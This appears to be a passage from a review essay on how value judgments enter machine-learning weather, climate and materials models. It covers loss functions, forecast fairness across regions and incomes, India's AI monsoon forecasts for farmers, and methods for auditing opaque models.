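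Odds make the second point easy to check. A probability of 20% means odds of 0.25, and 80% means odds of 4. Each new piece of evidence changes them by this rule:

new odds = old odds × (chance of this evidence if the claim is true ÷ chance of it if the claim is false)

Suppose two scientists give a claim probabilities of 20% and 80%, and then five independent results come in, each three times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. Both scientists multiply their odds by 3⁵ = 243, which brings them to 98.4% and 99.9%, so their original disagreement hardly matters any more. Cassini adds the condition that nobody starts at or very near 0% or 100%.

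The reply works well for weather forecasting, where new observations test forecasts every day. It fails under underspecification. If two climate emulators fit the historical record equally well, the record is equally likely under both, and the ratio in the formula is 1. The two scientists then stay at 20% and 80%, however long the record becomes. No one can observe a world whose ocean is 4 °C warmer, so they lack the evidence that would bring them to agree. Cassini acknowledges that values may have a significant influence while evidence is scarce, and evidence about large future warming will stay scarce for decades.

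Parker and Winsberg's argument also applies to the likelihood ratio. Scientists often need a model to calculate how likely the evidence would be if a claim were true, so two teams that build their models with different priorities may calculate different ratios from the same observation.

### From climate models to machine learning

Some philosophers argue that machine learning must be value-laden because data never determine a single model. Gabbrielle Johnson argues that a learning program needs further principles, such as a preference for simplicity, to choose between models, and that no sharp line separates these principles from social values. Ravit Dotan's version of the argument relies on the no-free-lunch theorem, which implies that every learning method performs badly in some possible situations. Accuracy alone therefore cannot justify a choice of method without assumptions about the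 problem.

Sterkenburg objects to these arguments in *Values in Machine Learning* because the extra assumptions can be factual beliefs about the subject. In 1989, a team designed a neural network to read handwritten postcodes. The team assumed that a feature worth detecting in one part of an image, such as an edge, is probably worth detecting elsewhere too. This assumption goes beyond the training data, but the reason for it is accuracy, not a social value. Even if no such belief can be fully justified, as a sceptic might insist, values do not supply the missing justification.

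Sterkenburg nevertheless reaches a similar conclusion by looking at how people build these systems. The postcode team wanted to minimise the number of misread digits. Its training method required an error measure that changes smoothly, which a count of mistakes does not, so the team used squared error. Squared error was not the only reasonable substitute on grounds of accuracy. Such practical judgments are unavoidable, although Sterkenburg leaves open whether mere convenience should count as a value. Sterkenburg also sets inductive risk aside, while noting that philosophers generally consider it the strongest argument against the value-free ideal.

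Sterkenburg distinguishes the reasons that move someone to make a choice from the reasons that justify it. The distinction helps when nobody consciously weighed any harms. For example, a developer may use squared error because the software offers it. Someone who relies on the forecast still needs to know whether squared error is justified for their purpose, and that can depend on values even if the developer's motive did not.

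Some climate scientists had hoped that machine learning would remove human judgment from their models. *Machine learning and the quest for objectivity in climate model parameterization* (Jebeile, Lam and colleagues, 2023) examines two ways of applying it to the formulas that represent clouds and other small-scale processes. One group of researchers keeps the formulas and uses machine learning to tune them, while the other replaces them with neural networks.

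Statistical emulators used for tuning and neural networks built into climate models both still need experts. With emulators, someone has to judge when adding more terms has stopped helping, and whether a remaining mismatch comes from badly set parameters or from the formula itself. In one neural network project, the climate model became unstable and crashed when the team connected the network. The team fixed this by withholding upper-atmosphere humidity and temperature from the network, a step the team called "a rather crude human intervention". The team also described the choice of loss function as subjective. In another project, the network made the simulation 20 times faster but could not reproduce a 4 °C warming unless its training data included such a case.

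Jebeile and colleagues conclude that machine learning changes the kind of judgment involved without reducing the amount. It may even increase subjectivity for a while, because few people have a long record of success with these methods yet. But subjective judgment is not always value judgment. Deciding which inputs make a model crash takes experience, but it need not involve anyone's interests. Jebeile and colleagues found that social values played little visible part in their cases, probably because most were demonstrations on simulated or simplified worlds. They expect values to matter more once such models run on real data.

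Ratti (2026), in *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science*, asks whether scientists keep control of research when they use models they cannot interpret. For Ratti, control means that scientists can check that a model meets the standards of their field (tracking) and understand how it reached its result (tracing). Ratti argues that opacity removes control only for some goals. For example, biologists cannot turn a large model of cancer genes into an explanation of how the disease works, but they can check its tumour classifications against clinical and laboratory measurements.

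Scientists also keep some control because they decide what counts as good performance. Ratti's example is the F-measure, which combines precision and recall, the two measures used earlier to compare forecasts of records:

F = (1 + β²) × precision × recall ÷ (β² × precision + recall)

Whoever uses the score has to choose β. A value of 2 gives more weight to finding every case, while 0.5 gives more weight to avoiding false alarms. The forecasts of record heat in 2022 described earlier show how much this choice matters. The scores below are calculated from the forecasts' published rates of misses and false alarms, and higher is better.

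| Model | Precision | Recall | F with β = 0.5 | F with β = 1 | F with β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRES | 35% | 53% | 0.38 | **0.42** | **0.48** |
| GraphCast | 50% | 30% | 0.44 | 0.38 | 0.33 |
| Aurora | 71% | 27% | **0.54** | 0.39 | 0.31 |

Aurora performs better than HRES with β = 0.5 and worse with the other two values. A user can't choose β by collecting more weather data, because the choice depends on how harmful misses and false alarms are to that user.

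Ratti adds that the choice of model can also influence what scientists value. Because these models predict better than they explain, scientists who adopt them may come to treat prediction as the main aim of their field. This may matter little to a weather service, but it matters more to a climate scientist who needs to know why an emulator shows the land cooling.

### Three choices put to the test

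Squared error treats a forecast that is 3 degrees too low as being as bad as one that is 3 degrees too high, but many users would disagree. Suppose the harm grows in proportion to the error, but at different rates in the two directions. In the earlier example, with a 90% chance of 38 °C and a 10% chance of 44 °C, the best single forecast is then 38 °C, unless a degree too low is more than nine times as bad as a degree too high, in which case it is 44 °C. A hospital preparing for heatstroke patients and a shop ordering ice cream could reasonably want different forecasts from the same evidence. Using squared error to produce a single number therefore involves inductive risk, even if developers chose it for convenience.

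Squared error has a much stronger technical justification when it scores probabilities. With the Brier score, which uses squared error, forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probabilities they believe, regardless of the relative harm of misses and false alarms.

AIMIP's organisers left out carbon dioxide because they expected models to use its concentration to identify the year. That reason is factual, so it fits Sterkenburg's account of assumptions based on beliefs about the subject. The choice also meets Douglas's first two conditions, because it was unclear which option would be more accurate and each risks a different error. Whether it meets the third depends on how the model is used. In a research comparison, other scientists can find and correct the error. If a government used such a model to plan for heat, underestimating land warming could lead to deaths.

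But weighing those harms would not have produced a good model. Both options are flawed because the historical record does not separate the effects of carbon dioxide from those of the ocean, and the Bayesian reply fails for the same reason. Clark and colleagues instead simulated different training data, which helped.

The stability cutoff is the choice closest to Rudner's original case, because a crystal is either listed as stable or not. Suppose that the errors in calculated energies follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.04 eV per atom, and ignore everything else known about a crystal. A crystal exactly on the hull has a 50% chance of being truly stable, and one 0.05 eV above it has about an 11% chance. By the formula for inductive risk, a cutoff of 0 suits a laboratory that considers a missed material and a failed experiment equally bad, while a cutoff of 0.05 suits one that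 considers a missed material eight or nine times as bad. On the aims approach, the people who run a public database for both laboratories should not choose the cutoff for them, but can publish the energies with their likely errors and let each laboratory set its own.

These results suggest three groups, and the same technique can belong to more than one of them.

| Group | Choice | Why it belongs there |
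|---|---|---|
| Has a best technical answer for a stated purpose | Squared error as a score for probabilities | The true probability gets the best expected score |
| | Training on independent changes in carbon dioxide and the ocean, to predict the effect of each | Data in which both rise together cannot separate them |
| Depends on whose purpose counts | Squared error for a single temperature forecast | Users differ in how much harm each kind of error does them |
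| | The stability cutoff | Laboratories differ in what a failed experiment costs them |
| | The weight of temperature against wind in a loss function | A wind farm and a hospital need different variables |
| Forced by cost or available data | Including or leaving out carbon dioxide when training only on ERA5 | There is only one climate record, and either option leaves a fault |
| | Using PBE energies for a very large set of crystals | The more accurate functional takes about five times as long |

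Developers need to state a purpose for choices in the first group. If they do not, users cannot tell whether the technical answer is right for them, and the choice in effect moves to the second group.

The third group also involves value judgments, because someone decided how much to spend and which data to collect. In *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning*, Dotan and Milli (2020) describe how researchers increasingly judged methods by their performance with plenty of data and computing power after a neural network won a large image-recognition contest in 2012. They argue that this standard favours organisations that can afford both, and that it does some harm to privacy and the environment. Using PBE may be unavoidable for a small team, but it is a choice for a company with five times the computing budget.

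### What reporting probabilities requires

Jeffrey's division of labour is still the best defence of the value-free ideal, and it can work for many of the choices in the second group. If a model reports the chance of every relevant outcome, neither the hospital nor the ice-cream shop has to accept the other's view of which errors matter. But many current systems do not meet the requirements for this.

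A forecasting model must report a range of outcomes with their probabilities, because a user who would act on a 10% risk of 44 °C cannot tell from a single forecast of 38.6 °C whether that risk exists. Most learned models of crystal stability have the same limitation if they give one energy without a distribution of likely errors.

The probabilities must also match how often the events happen. In 2022, heat records occurred 1.48 times as often as the uncorrected physics-based ensemble had predicted. If that ratio held for every forecast, a stated chance of 20% would mean an actual chance of about 30%. A health agency whose values lead it to issue warnings at 25% would then fail to issue one when the actual chance was above its threshold. Users also need to know which reference product the developers used for this check.

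Such a check is impossible for conditions that no one has observed. A climate emulator can still produce a precise probability for a world 4 °C warmer, but its developers may be unwilling to vouch for it. Parker advises scientists using physics-based models to give a range broad enough to reflect what they know, and this advice applies to emulators too. A range taken from several emulators could still be too narrow if all of them were trained on the same record.

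Even a model that met all these demands would reflect its developers' priorities. They have limited data and computing power, so they must decide which variables, places and events the model should predict best. Users can apply their own values only to the probabilities that the model was built to estimate well.

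## Who bears the errors of a globally trained model?

The people most exposed to a global model's errors live in places that count for little in the average error it is trained to minimise, or in places where the reference product is poor. ECMWF's AI model, AIFS, forecasts better than its physics-based counterpart in most regions, rich and poor, but one study found that AIFS works best in rich, densely populated areas. Even neighbours who receive the same forecast can fare differently, because protecting themselves costs them different amounts.

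### What a global average counts

Most weather models use a grid of latitude and longitude, whose cells become narrower towards the poles. Without a correction, the many small polar cells would have too much influence on training. As Masi and Balestriero (2025), in *SAFE*, explain, developers therefore weight each cell's error by its area:

global error = sum over all cells of (area × squared error) ÷ total area

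Weighting errors by area is a reasonable choice for a model of the whole atmosphere, since weather over the ocean later reaches land. But it counts an error over a square kilometre of empty ocean as much as the same error over a square kilometre of Lagos.

Suppose the ocean covers 71% of the planet and cities cover 1%, and the squared error is 1 everywhere. A new version of the model cuts the error over the ocean by 5% and doubles it in cities. The error averaged over the planet's surface falls to 0.97, so the new version counts as an improvement. But if half of all people live in cities and the rest live elsewhere on land, the error averaged over people rises from 1 to 1.5.

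Squaring the errors also favours places where temperature varies more. Temperature changes far more from day to day in Canada than in Indonesia, so forecasts for Canada have larger errors, and improving those forecasts reduces the training loss more.

The ERA5 dataset has a value for every cell at every hour, however few instruments are nearby, though the values are less accurate where observations are sparse. Mozaffari, Duarte and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Rise of AI in Weather and Climate Information* that regions with dense observations also dominate the loss, but this is doubtful for models trained on ERA5 because sparsely observed regions have just as many values per cell.

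The loss of accuracy can be serious. Mozaffari and colleagues list temperature errors in ERA5 over the Ethiopian highlands and a drying trend in parts of the Amazon that rain gauges do not show. ERA5 also relies on fixed maps of land use, so it misses effects of deforestation. A test against ERA5 would not reveal that a model had learned these errors.

### Errors by income and region

SAFE is a software package that breaks down a model's errors by country, region, income group, and land or water. Masi and Balestriero used it to compare six AI models' forecasts for 2020 with ERA5. In 12-hour forecasts, four of the six models had their largest temperature errors in low-income countries. In forecasts of two days or longer, errors rose with income in all six. The table shows the difference between the income groups with the largest and smallest errors, for temperature about 1.5 km above sea level.

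| Forecast length | GraphCast | FuXi | NeuralGCM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | 0.06 °C | 0.06 °C | 0.05 °C |
| 4 days | 0.39 °C | 0.38 °C | 0.35 °C |
| 7 days | 1.37 °C | 1.16 °C | 1.31 °C |
| 10 days | 2.06 °C | 1.60 °C | 2.07 °C |

Masi and Balestriero describe this as a growing bias against high-income countries, but geography is a likelier explanation. Many rich countries lie in the middle latitudes, where the weather is more changeable and therefore harder to predict. A fairer comparison would measure each model against a local baseline:

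skill = 1 − (model's error ÷ baseline's error)

For example, a tropical forecast with an error of 1 °C has a skill of 17% if climatology has an error of 1.2 °C. A forecast for a northern country with an error of 2 °C has a skill of 60% if climatology has an error of 5 °C. The northern forecast has twice the error but is much more useful.

A team led by Ciira wa Maina in Kenya compared GraphCast's forecasts with data from more than 100 weather stations across Africa. Errors in rainfall and temperature were about twice as large as is typical for Europe, according to Russo (2026). Maina attributes this to GraphCast's training data, ERA5, which does not always capture local African weather, and wants to fine-tune the model on regional data. The team did not test a physics-based model in the same way, so its results don't show whether using AI widened the gap between Africa and Europe.

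### Do AI models widen the gap?

According to Mozaffari and colleagues, Linsenmeier and Shrader found in 2023 that physics-based temperature forecasts were more accurate seven days ahead in high-income countries than one day ahead in low-income countries.

Olivetti and Messori (2025, *Whose weather is it?*) compared AIFS with HRES, using ERA5 as the truth, to find out who gains from AI weather forecasting. They used two fairness tests. Forecasts should improve in the same share of grid cells at every income level, and neither income nor population density should predict where they improve after accounting for latitude, longitude and elevation. AIFS was better than HRES in most regions and for most groups but did not fully pass either test. On average, it worked best in rich, densely populated areas.

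In a later analysis, *Does better mean better forecasts for everyone?*, Ben Bouallègue, Janoušek and Olivetti (2025) did not find the same advantage for rich areas. They compared AIFS with ECMWF's physics-based control forecast for near-surface temperature in summer 2025. In the northern middle latitudes, AIFS was better at roughly 60–80% of grid points. Its advantage was more common over flat land, perhaps because more weather stations are at low altitude. Of the four types of area they examined (land, flat, urban and high-income), high-income areas were the least likely to benefit relative to the region as a whole. They consider the income and urban results weak, and their analysis leaves out the tropics, where many of the poorest countries are.

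Both studies count the places where forecasts improved, which does not show how much they improved. If 90% of rich areas gained 1% in accuracy and 60% of poor areas gained 10%, rich areas would score higher on this measure even though the accuracy gap narrowed. The evidence therefore supports the claim that AIFS improves forecasts in most places, but does not show whether the accuracy gap is growing.

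Olivetti and Messori point out that disparities in AI models often come from design decisions, such as weighting schemes, that developers can change. Developers could give more weight to places that currently get poor forecasts, or penalise uneven performance. Either change might lower average accuracy worldwide, and giving a region more weight does not help if the reference product is wrong there.

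AI may do more to narrow the gap between countries that can produce forecasts and those that cannot. A weather service without a supercomputer can run an open AI model, test it against its own records and correct it. Most countries still cannot train a new global model.

### One forecast, two users

The value of a forecast also depends on what its user can do about bad weather. In the standard cost-loss model, protection costs *C* and prevents a loss *L*. If the probability of bad weather is *p*, a user who does nothing loses *p* × *L* on average, and a user who protects pays *C*. Protecting is cheaper on average when

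*p* > *C* ÷ *L*

This applies the rule for inductive risk to money, because a false alarm wastes *C* and a miss costs *L* − *C* more than protecting would have.

Suppose frost would cost each of two growers 100. Ana can cover her plants for 10, so her cost-to-loss ratio is 0.1. Ben has to hire heaters for 50, so his is 0.5. Over 100 nights, a reliable forecast gives a 5% chance of frost on 60 nights, 30% on 30 nights and 80% on 10 nights. Frost therefore occurs on 3 + 9 + 8 = 20 nights. The table shows each grower's total cost, including losses.

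| Information they receive | Ana's total | Ben's total |
|---|---|---|
| No forecast, only the average risk of 20% | 1,000 (always protects) | 2,000 (never protects) |
| The probability each night | 700 | 1,700 |
| A warning when the chance is 30% or more | 700 | 2,300 |
| A warning only when the chance is 80% | 1,300 | 1,700 |

If the forecast gives probabilities, Ana and Ben both do as well as it allows. A yes-or-no warning can do that for only one of them, and the other would be better off ignoring it. Compared with having no forecast, Ben pays 300 more if he follows the frequent warnings, and Ana pays 300 more if she relies on the rare ones.

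Aitken, Masiwal and colleagues (2026) prove in *Designing probabilistic AI monsoon forecasts to inform agricultural decision-making* that if forecast probabilities match how often events happen, no user can expect to do worse with them than with a yes-or-no message derived from them.

A model's probabilities need to be accurate where the user lives. Suppose events forecast at 30% happen 5% of the time in one region and 55% in another, with equally many forecasts in each. Across both regions they happen 30% of the time, so a global check would not reveal the errors. A farmer in the first region could pay for protection she does not need, while a farmer in the second could leave his crop exposed when he ought to protect it.

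### Averages over people

Biology has the same problem when developers average over people instead of places. People of European ancestry supply most of the data in large genetic studies. A predictor trained on this data may rely on a DNA variant that does not cause a disease itself but is often inherited with one that does. The two variants occur together more often in some populations than in others, so the predictor may be less accurate for people whose ancestry is rare in the training data.

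A model's overall accuracy can rise while its accuracy for a smaller group falls. Suppose a test includes 800 people of European ancestry and 200 others, and a model is right for 90% of the first group and 60% of the second. Its overall accuracy is 84%. A new version is right for 92% and 56%, which raises the overall accuracy to 84.8% even though the model has become worse for the group it was already less accurate for. Publishing the accuracy for each group would reveal the change, provided each group is large enough for its accuracy to be measured reliably.

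Each cell line comes from a single donor, so testing a cell model on three cell lines, as in the final test of the 2026 Virtual Cell Challenge, covers the genomes of at most three people. Adding more data of the same kind would preserve this imbalance, as it would the species bias in protein models.

### India's monsoon forecasts

In 2025, India's agriculture ministry sent about 38 million farmers AI-based forecasts of the start of the monsoon rains. The researchers behind the forecasts chose tests suited to deciding when to plant. A farmer who plants after the first rain can lose the crop if a long dry spell follows. *Decision-oriented benchmarking to transform AI weather forecast access* (Masiwal, Aitken and colleagues, 2026) describes the tests, which covered six AI models and ECMWF's physics-based model.

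| Decision | What the team chose | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Event to predict | The first five-day wet spell with rainfall typical of the local wet season | Most public forecasts give only the monsoon's arrival in Kerala, in the far south |
| Truth | Measurements from Indian rain gauges | ERA5 is too dry in the north-west and too wet in the south-east |
| Start of forecasts | Twice a week from May | Starting just before a known onset would hide false alarms |
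| Errors | Days early or late, missed onsets and false alarms | A false alarm can lead a farmer to plant too early |

No model was best on every measure and in every region. For forecasts up to 15 days ahead in the main monsoon zone, most models' errors were about two days smaller than the errors from using the average historical date as the forecast.

The team chose AIFS and NeuralGCM partly for practical reasons. It ruled out GraphCast because its longer forecasts were poor and farmers need several weeks' notice. FuXi predicted no onset in some summers, and GenCast needed about 100 times as much computing as the other AI models, so the team could not test it on enough past years.

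The choice of baseline changed what the team could send. The usual baseline, climatology, gives each week a fixed probability of monsoon onset, however the season develops. But a farmer who has seen no monsoon rain by late June knows that it is still to come. Aitken and colleagues built a baseline that includes this knowledge. For one area in south-central India, climatology gives a 9% chance of onset in the week after 26 June, while the new baseline gives 42% if the rains have not yet started.

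Judged against this stricter baseline, the AI models' forecasts for more than a week ahead were not good enough to send out on their own. Aitken and colleagues therefore used a statistical model to combine both models' rainfall forecasts with the baseline. In tests on 2000–2024, the combination improved on the baseline's Brier score by about 15% at one week and by less at longer range, though it still helped at four weeks. Some of those years were in the AI models' training data, which could have inflated the improvement, although the team found no clear sign of this.

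The ministry sent weekly text messages with the probabilities to farmers in 13 states. The researchers had used focus groups to make the wording clearer. Each forecast covered a grid cell about 200 km across, so one message had to serve more than a million farmers on average. The team selected cells partly by how well the models performed there, and avoided areas where onset dates vary widely within a cell. This protected farmers from poor forecasts, but left some of those with the least predictable rain without a forecast.

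The 2025 season was a hard test because the monsoon reached the mainland on 24 May, eight days early, then stalled for more than two weeks. The forecasts captured this pause, and their Brier score was about 20% better than that of climatology, which did badly in such an unusual year. However, in seven of the 28 cells that received forecasts, the local rains had started before the first message went out. Aitken and colleagues left these late forecasts out of the score, which is a fair way to judge the model but leaves out farmers whom the service had failed.

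It is harder to establish whether farmers benefited. *Pioneering AI-powered weather forecasting for 38 million Indian farmers*, by Precision Development, a partner in the programme, quotes a farmer who came to trust the forecasts. The University of Chicago, another partner, cites research in which early forecasts nearly doubled farmers' annual incomes, but does not present this as a result of the 2025 messages.

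Aitken and colleagues argue that income is the wrong measure of benefit. In their example, a farmer buys drought insurance only when a forecast shows a high risk. The farmer's average income falls from 90 to 89.7, but the farmer is better off because a drought would no longer be ruinous. They propose measuring whether farmers change their decisions. A changed decision indicates a benefit only if the forecasts are reliable and farmers understand them.

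India's weather service launched its own AI monsoon model in May 2026 (Mukherjee, *IMD Launches AI Monsoon Forecast Model*, 2026). In September, the OpenAI Foundation announced $60 million to bring AI forecasts to 100 million farmers in three years (*AI forecasting for smallholder farmers*, 2026).

Other countries may lack India's 124 years of rain-gauge records. When Aitken and colleagues gave their baseline fewer years of data, the combined forecast lost little accuracy. But they could measure that loss only because India has so many gauges. A country with few gauges would find it harder to tell whether its forecasts were good enough to send.

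## How can a user uncover choices that a finished model does not disclose?

A user can find many undisclosed choices, or at least their effects, by auditing the model with a planned set of tests and document checks. How much an audit reveals depends mainly on the user's access. Someone who has only a file of forecasts can look for leakage and impossible values. Someone who can run the model can also change its inputs, and someone who has its weights (the internal numbers that training adjusts) can look for the part responsible for an error. A user usually has to retrain the model to measure the effect of a particular choice.

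In *Moving beyond post-hoc XAI*, O'Loughlin, Li and colleagues distinguish three levels of understanding that roughly follow this order. Instrumental understanding means knowing how well a model performs. Statistical understanding means knowing how its outputs depend on its inputs. Component-level understanding means knowing which part of the model causes a success or failure. Climate scientists sometimes reach this level by tracing an error to a formula for clouds.

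### With the outputs only

The simplest test is to compare a model's errors in its training years with its errors in later years. *A Comparison of Uncertainty in AI and Dynamical Climate Ensembles* (Landsberg, McAfee and colleagues, 2026) reports both for the AIMIP climate models. Over land, ACE2.1-ERA5 and NeuralGCM had similar average errors in the training years, at 0.09 °C and 0.07 °C too warm. In 2015–2024, ACE2.1-ERA5 was 0.60 °C too cold, while NeuralGCM was 0.08 °C too cold.

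The comparison does not explain the difference, because a model would do worse in later years if it had memorised its training years or if it responded too weakly to continued warming. The user also needs to know when the training data ended. If the developer does not say, a sudden loss of accuracy can suggest the date, as in the AIMIP model whose winds above the equator matched ERA5 almost perfectly until 2014.

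A second test looks for leakage, which occurs when test cases or close relatives of them are in the training data. Kelp and colleagues warn that random splits cause leakage in Earth science, because neighbouring days and places resemble each other. Suppose a developer puts 20% of all days into the test set at random. The chance that the day before or the day after a test day is in the training data is

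1 − 0.2 × 0.2 = 96%

A model could then score well by interpolating between days it has seen. Setting aside whole years or whole regions avoids most of this.

A user cannot change how the developer divided the data into training and test sets, but can group the test cases by their distance from the training data, measured in years, kilometres or similarity. The tests that sorted protein complexes by similarity used this method. If accuracy falls with distance, the overall score partly reflects how closely the test cases resemble the training data. Distant cases may also be harder, and scoring a simple baseline on the same groups helps to check for this. The user cannot make these comparisons if the developer neither releases nor describes the training data.

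A third test checks whether the outputs obey a known relation. Hu, Higuera-Mendieta and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Mechanistic Interpretability of an AI Foundation Model Fine-Tuned for Atmospheric Chemistry*, applied it to the air-pollution version of Aurora. In daylight, the sun splits nitrogen dioxide (NO₂) into nitric oxide (NO) and an oxygen atom, which goes on to form ozone. Nitric oxide also reacts with ozone to form nitrogen dioxide again. When the two processes balance,

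splitting rate × NO₂ = *k* × NO × ozone

where *k* is a known constant. Aurora predicts all three gases, so Hu and colleagues could calculate the splitting rate that its forecasts imply.

They did the same for CAMS, the European physics-based service whose data Aurora's developers used for training. The CAMS map was smooth and had a regional structure that fits the chemistry. Aurora's map was much noisier, and over large areas the calculation was impossible because at least one gas had a concentration of zero or less. The map also showed a pattern of squares three grid cells wide, which matches the blocks into which Aurora divides the globe, so the test revealed a design choice as well as a chemical fault.

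Ordinary scores had given little sign of this. In the developers' own evaluation, which Hu and colleagues cite, Aurora matched or beat CAMS on 76% of the quantities tested. The relation is a limited test because the two processes do not balance at night or near fresh emissions, so an odd splitting rate, unlike a negative concentration, is not always an error.

### With the ability to run the model

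A user who can run a model can change one thing and see whether the forecast responds as physics would suggest. Hakim and Masanam (2023), in *Dynamical Tests of a Deep-Learning Weather Prediction Model*, did this with Pangu-Weather. They first needed an atmosphere in which nothing happens, so that any change would come from their own disturbance. They started from the average weather of a season and subtracted the model's drift at every step:

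next state = model(current state) − [model(average state) − average state]

If the current state is the average state, the next state is the same. Hakim and Masanam then added a local disturbance.

The effects of a disturbance spread outwards at realistic speeds, although the researchers had expected an immediate response all over the world because nothing in the model's training forbids one. In one experiment, they lowered a pressure surface over the North Pacific and left the air at rest. The wind reached about 5 metres per second after an hour and 10 after three hours. By the sixth hour it had turned to blow almost along the contours of the disturbance, as it would under the Earth's rotation. In another experiment, a weak low-pressure system in the tropical Atlantic grew into a hurricane only if its initial pressure was more than about 5 hectopascals below normal.

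Removing an input is a stronger version of the same test. When Hakim and Masanam set the humidity to zero, the storm decayed, which fits the physics because hurricanes draw their energy from condensing water vapour. But a completely dry atmosphere is unlike anything in the training data, so the decay does not prove that the model represents that process. They also judged how realistic the results were by comparing them with theory and earlier studies, without repeating the experiments in a physics-based model.

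The experiments did reveal the effect of the developers' choice to build Pangu-Weather from four separately trained networks, for steps of 1, 3, 6 and 24 hours. When Hakim and Masanam combined the networks in one forecast, the rate of change jumped wherever the forecast switched from one network to another. The jumps did no obvious harm to the rest of the forecast, but they would distort a calculation of how fast something changes.

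Hu and colleagues ran a perturbation test on Aurora, adding the same amount of both nitrogen oxides everywhere and running the model for five days. With 5 extra parts per billion, ozone fell in 89% of surface grid cells after 12 hours, and median ozone was 6.1 parts per billion lower. The direction is plausible, because nitric oxide destroys ozone, but some concentrations became negative. After three days, median ozone was 0.5 parts per billion higher than without the change. They could not tell whether this reflected chemistry or a learned association between the extra gas and continuing emissions.

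The size of the change affected the prediction. With only 0.5 extra parts per billion, Aurora predicted more ozone in parts of South America, central Africa and Southeast Asia. Real ozone can respond this way where plants release many reactive gases. Aurora does not predict those gases, so it may have learned which regions respond this way without representing the reason. In that case, its predictions would fail if the vegetation changed.

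A user can also compare forecasts of a real event. A wildfire in Galicia, Spain, burned about 25,600 hectares in July 2022. In the CAMS forecast, a plume of carbon monoxide drifted north for two days. Aurora started from data containing the same plume but smoothed much of it away within 24 hours. Aurora receives average monthly emissions from human activity but no information about fires during the forecast. For people downwind, the peak in the plume matters more than the regional average.

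Users can also test a model by holding an input fixed. Researchers did this with ACE2 and found that its predictions wrongly tied land warming to carbon dioxide when the ocean was causing it. The simulated period must be about as long as in the intended use, because a short forecast can hide the fault.

Several software tools estimate which inputs mattered most for a prediction, but their results need checking too. O'Loughlin and colleagues cite a survey in which 84% of the practitioners interviewed had seen such tools give conflicting explanations of the same model. In 86% of responses to a related online study, people either settled the conflict by an arbitrary rule, such as preferring a favourite tool, or did not know what to do.

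### A different climate

Changing one input at a time does not show how a model handles many changes together. Users can test this with the climate of the mid-Holocene, about 6,000 years ago, when the Earth's slightly different orbit changed how sunlight was spread over the seasons but temperatures stayed mostly within the present range. *Paleoclimate Boundary Conditions as an Out-of-Sample Test for the Forced Response* describes ocean emulators trained on a physics-based simulation of the preindustrial climate and then driven with winds, heat and sunlight from a mid-Holocene simulation. In any region, at most 0.01% of the mid-Holocene temperatures and salinities fell outside the range in the training data, compared with up to 0.7% in a simulation of strong warming.

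One emulator reproduced the pattern of change in the seasons of the upper Pacific with a correlation of 0.87, but only about two thirds of its strength. Two baselines, a linear formula and a neural network given the winds, heat and sunlight but not the state of the ocean, had correlations of 0.13 and 0.27, so the emulator must have used information about the ocean itself. For the change in average temperature in the tropical Pacific, however, the network without ocean information scored 0.77 and the emulator 0.64, so a good match there is not evidence that an emulator has learned how the ocean works.

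The study also uncovered the choice of which saved version of the model to release, which few users would think to ask about. Developers save the model many times during training and commonly publish the version with the lowest test error. Most of the saved versions had similar test errors, between 0.18 and 0.36 °C, but their skill on the mid-Holocene varied much more. In one training run, the correlation for the Pacific ranged from 0.44 to 0.67 among the earlier versions and averaged 0.21 among the later ones. Across the emulators tested, a lower test error sometimes went with a better response to the new climate and sometimes with a worse one.

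The team reported results from an early version of the model because skill collapsed late in training. It found the collapse in the mid-Holocene results, so those results are no longer a fully independent test of the version it chose. An auditor who picks a version this way needs a second climate for the final score. The reference data in this test also come from a simulation, which has its own errors, and success in a past climate does not guarantee success in a much warmer one.

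### With the weights

Researchers with access to a model's weights can look for features, which are combinations of the model's internal numbers that become active under particular conditions. The weather model GraphCast holds 512 of these numbers at each of 40,962 points on the globe. In *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model*, MacMillan and Ouellette (2025) used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites those 512 numbers as a combination of a few features. The version they studied most used up to 32 features at each point, from a list of 4,096.

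They then compared the features with records of real weather. One feature became active mainly at tropical cyclones. As a cyclone detector, it had an F1 score of 0.48, while the best single number inside GraphCast scored 0.01. Two other features rose and fell with Arctic and Antarctic sea ice, although GraphCast receives no data on ice. Some features followed the model's grid instead of the weather, which shows the effect of a design choice, much as the small squares did in Aurora.

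A feature can match the weather by accident. MacMillan and Ouellette repeated the analysis on a GraphCast with random weights and again found features with daily and seasonal rhythms, because the weather data contain those rhythms. Sea ice is also seasonal, and they stress that they have shown only a correlation for it. The evidence for the cyclone feature is stronger, because amplifying it inside the model made the predicted storms more intense and weakening it made them less intense.

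Using a sparse autoencoder also involves contestable choices, such as how many features it can learn and how many can be active at once. *Tropical Cyclone Attributes in Sparse Autoencoder Features of an AI Weather Model* (2026) therefore treats the features only as candidates, whose physical meaning researchers must check against outside measurements.

Aurora's features were harder to interpret. Hu and colleagues found that the main internal patterns still followed weather and geography rather than chemistry. They then removed the ten most prominent features one at a time. Removing the strongest changed forecast surface ozone by 0.84 parts per billion on average and by as much as 24 in single grid cells. But ozone, nitrogen dioxide and the other pollutants all changed together, in patterns that matched no particular chemical process, which left the feature's role unclear.

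In November 2026, *Language-model agents map and edit the weights of climate emulators* described a much larger search. Under human direction, AI agents reduced groups of weights by 10%, measured how the next forecast step changed, and compared this with the effect of random changes of the same size. They tested 20 network components from several emulators. The reduction typically had a larger effect than the random change in nine components, about the same effect in six and a smaller effect in five. A large response to an edit is therefore not enough to show that a group of weights has a special role.

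The agents' maps were also unreliable for predicting longer runs. Before running ACE2-ERA5 for a year with altered weights, the team recorded 41 predictions based on its six-hour map, and only 12 proved fully correct. Within a month, four of the six edits it tracked had produced a pattern of change that looked more like the one expected from a different edit.

Some edits were still useful. One version of NeuralGCM broke down after about four months because its neural network amplified disturbances in the upper winds. Halving a small group of weights, together with a pressure correction from the developers, kept it running for years. In Pangu-Weather, another edit reduced the average cold error at 60 days from 2.09 to 0.78 °C. But in ten-day tests outside the training years, adding a fixed amount of warming after each step worked at least as well. An edit can reduce an error without fixing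 its cause, so an auditor should compare it with a simple correction before claiming to have found the cause.

### With access to training

Retraining is the most direct way to measure the effect of a choice. The auditor changes one choice, trains the model again and compares the results. The auditor needs to train each version with several random seeds, because two models can differ by chance alone.

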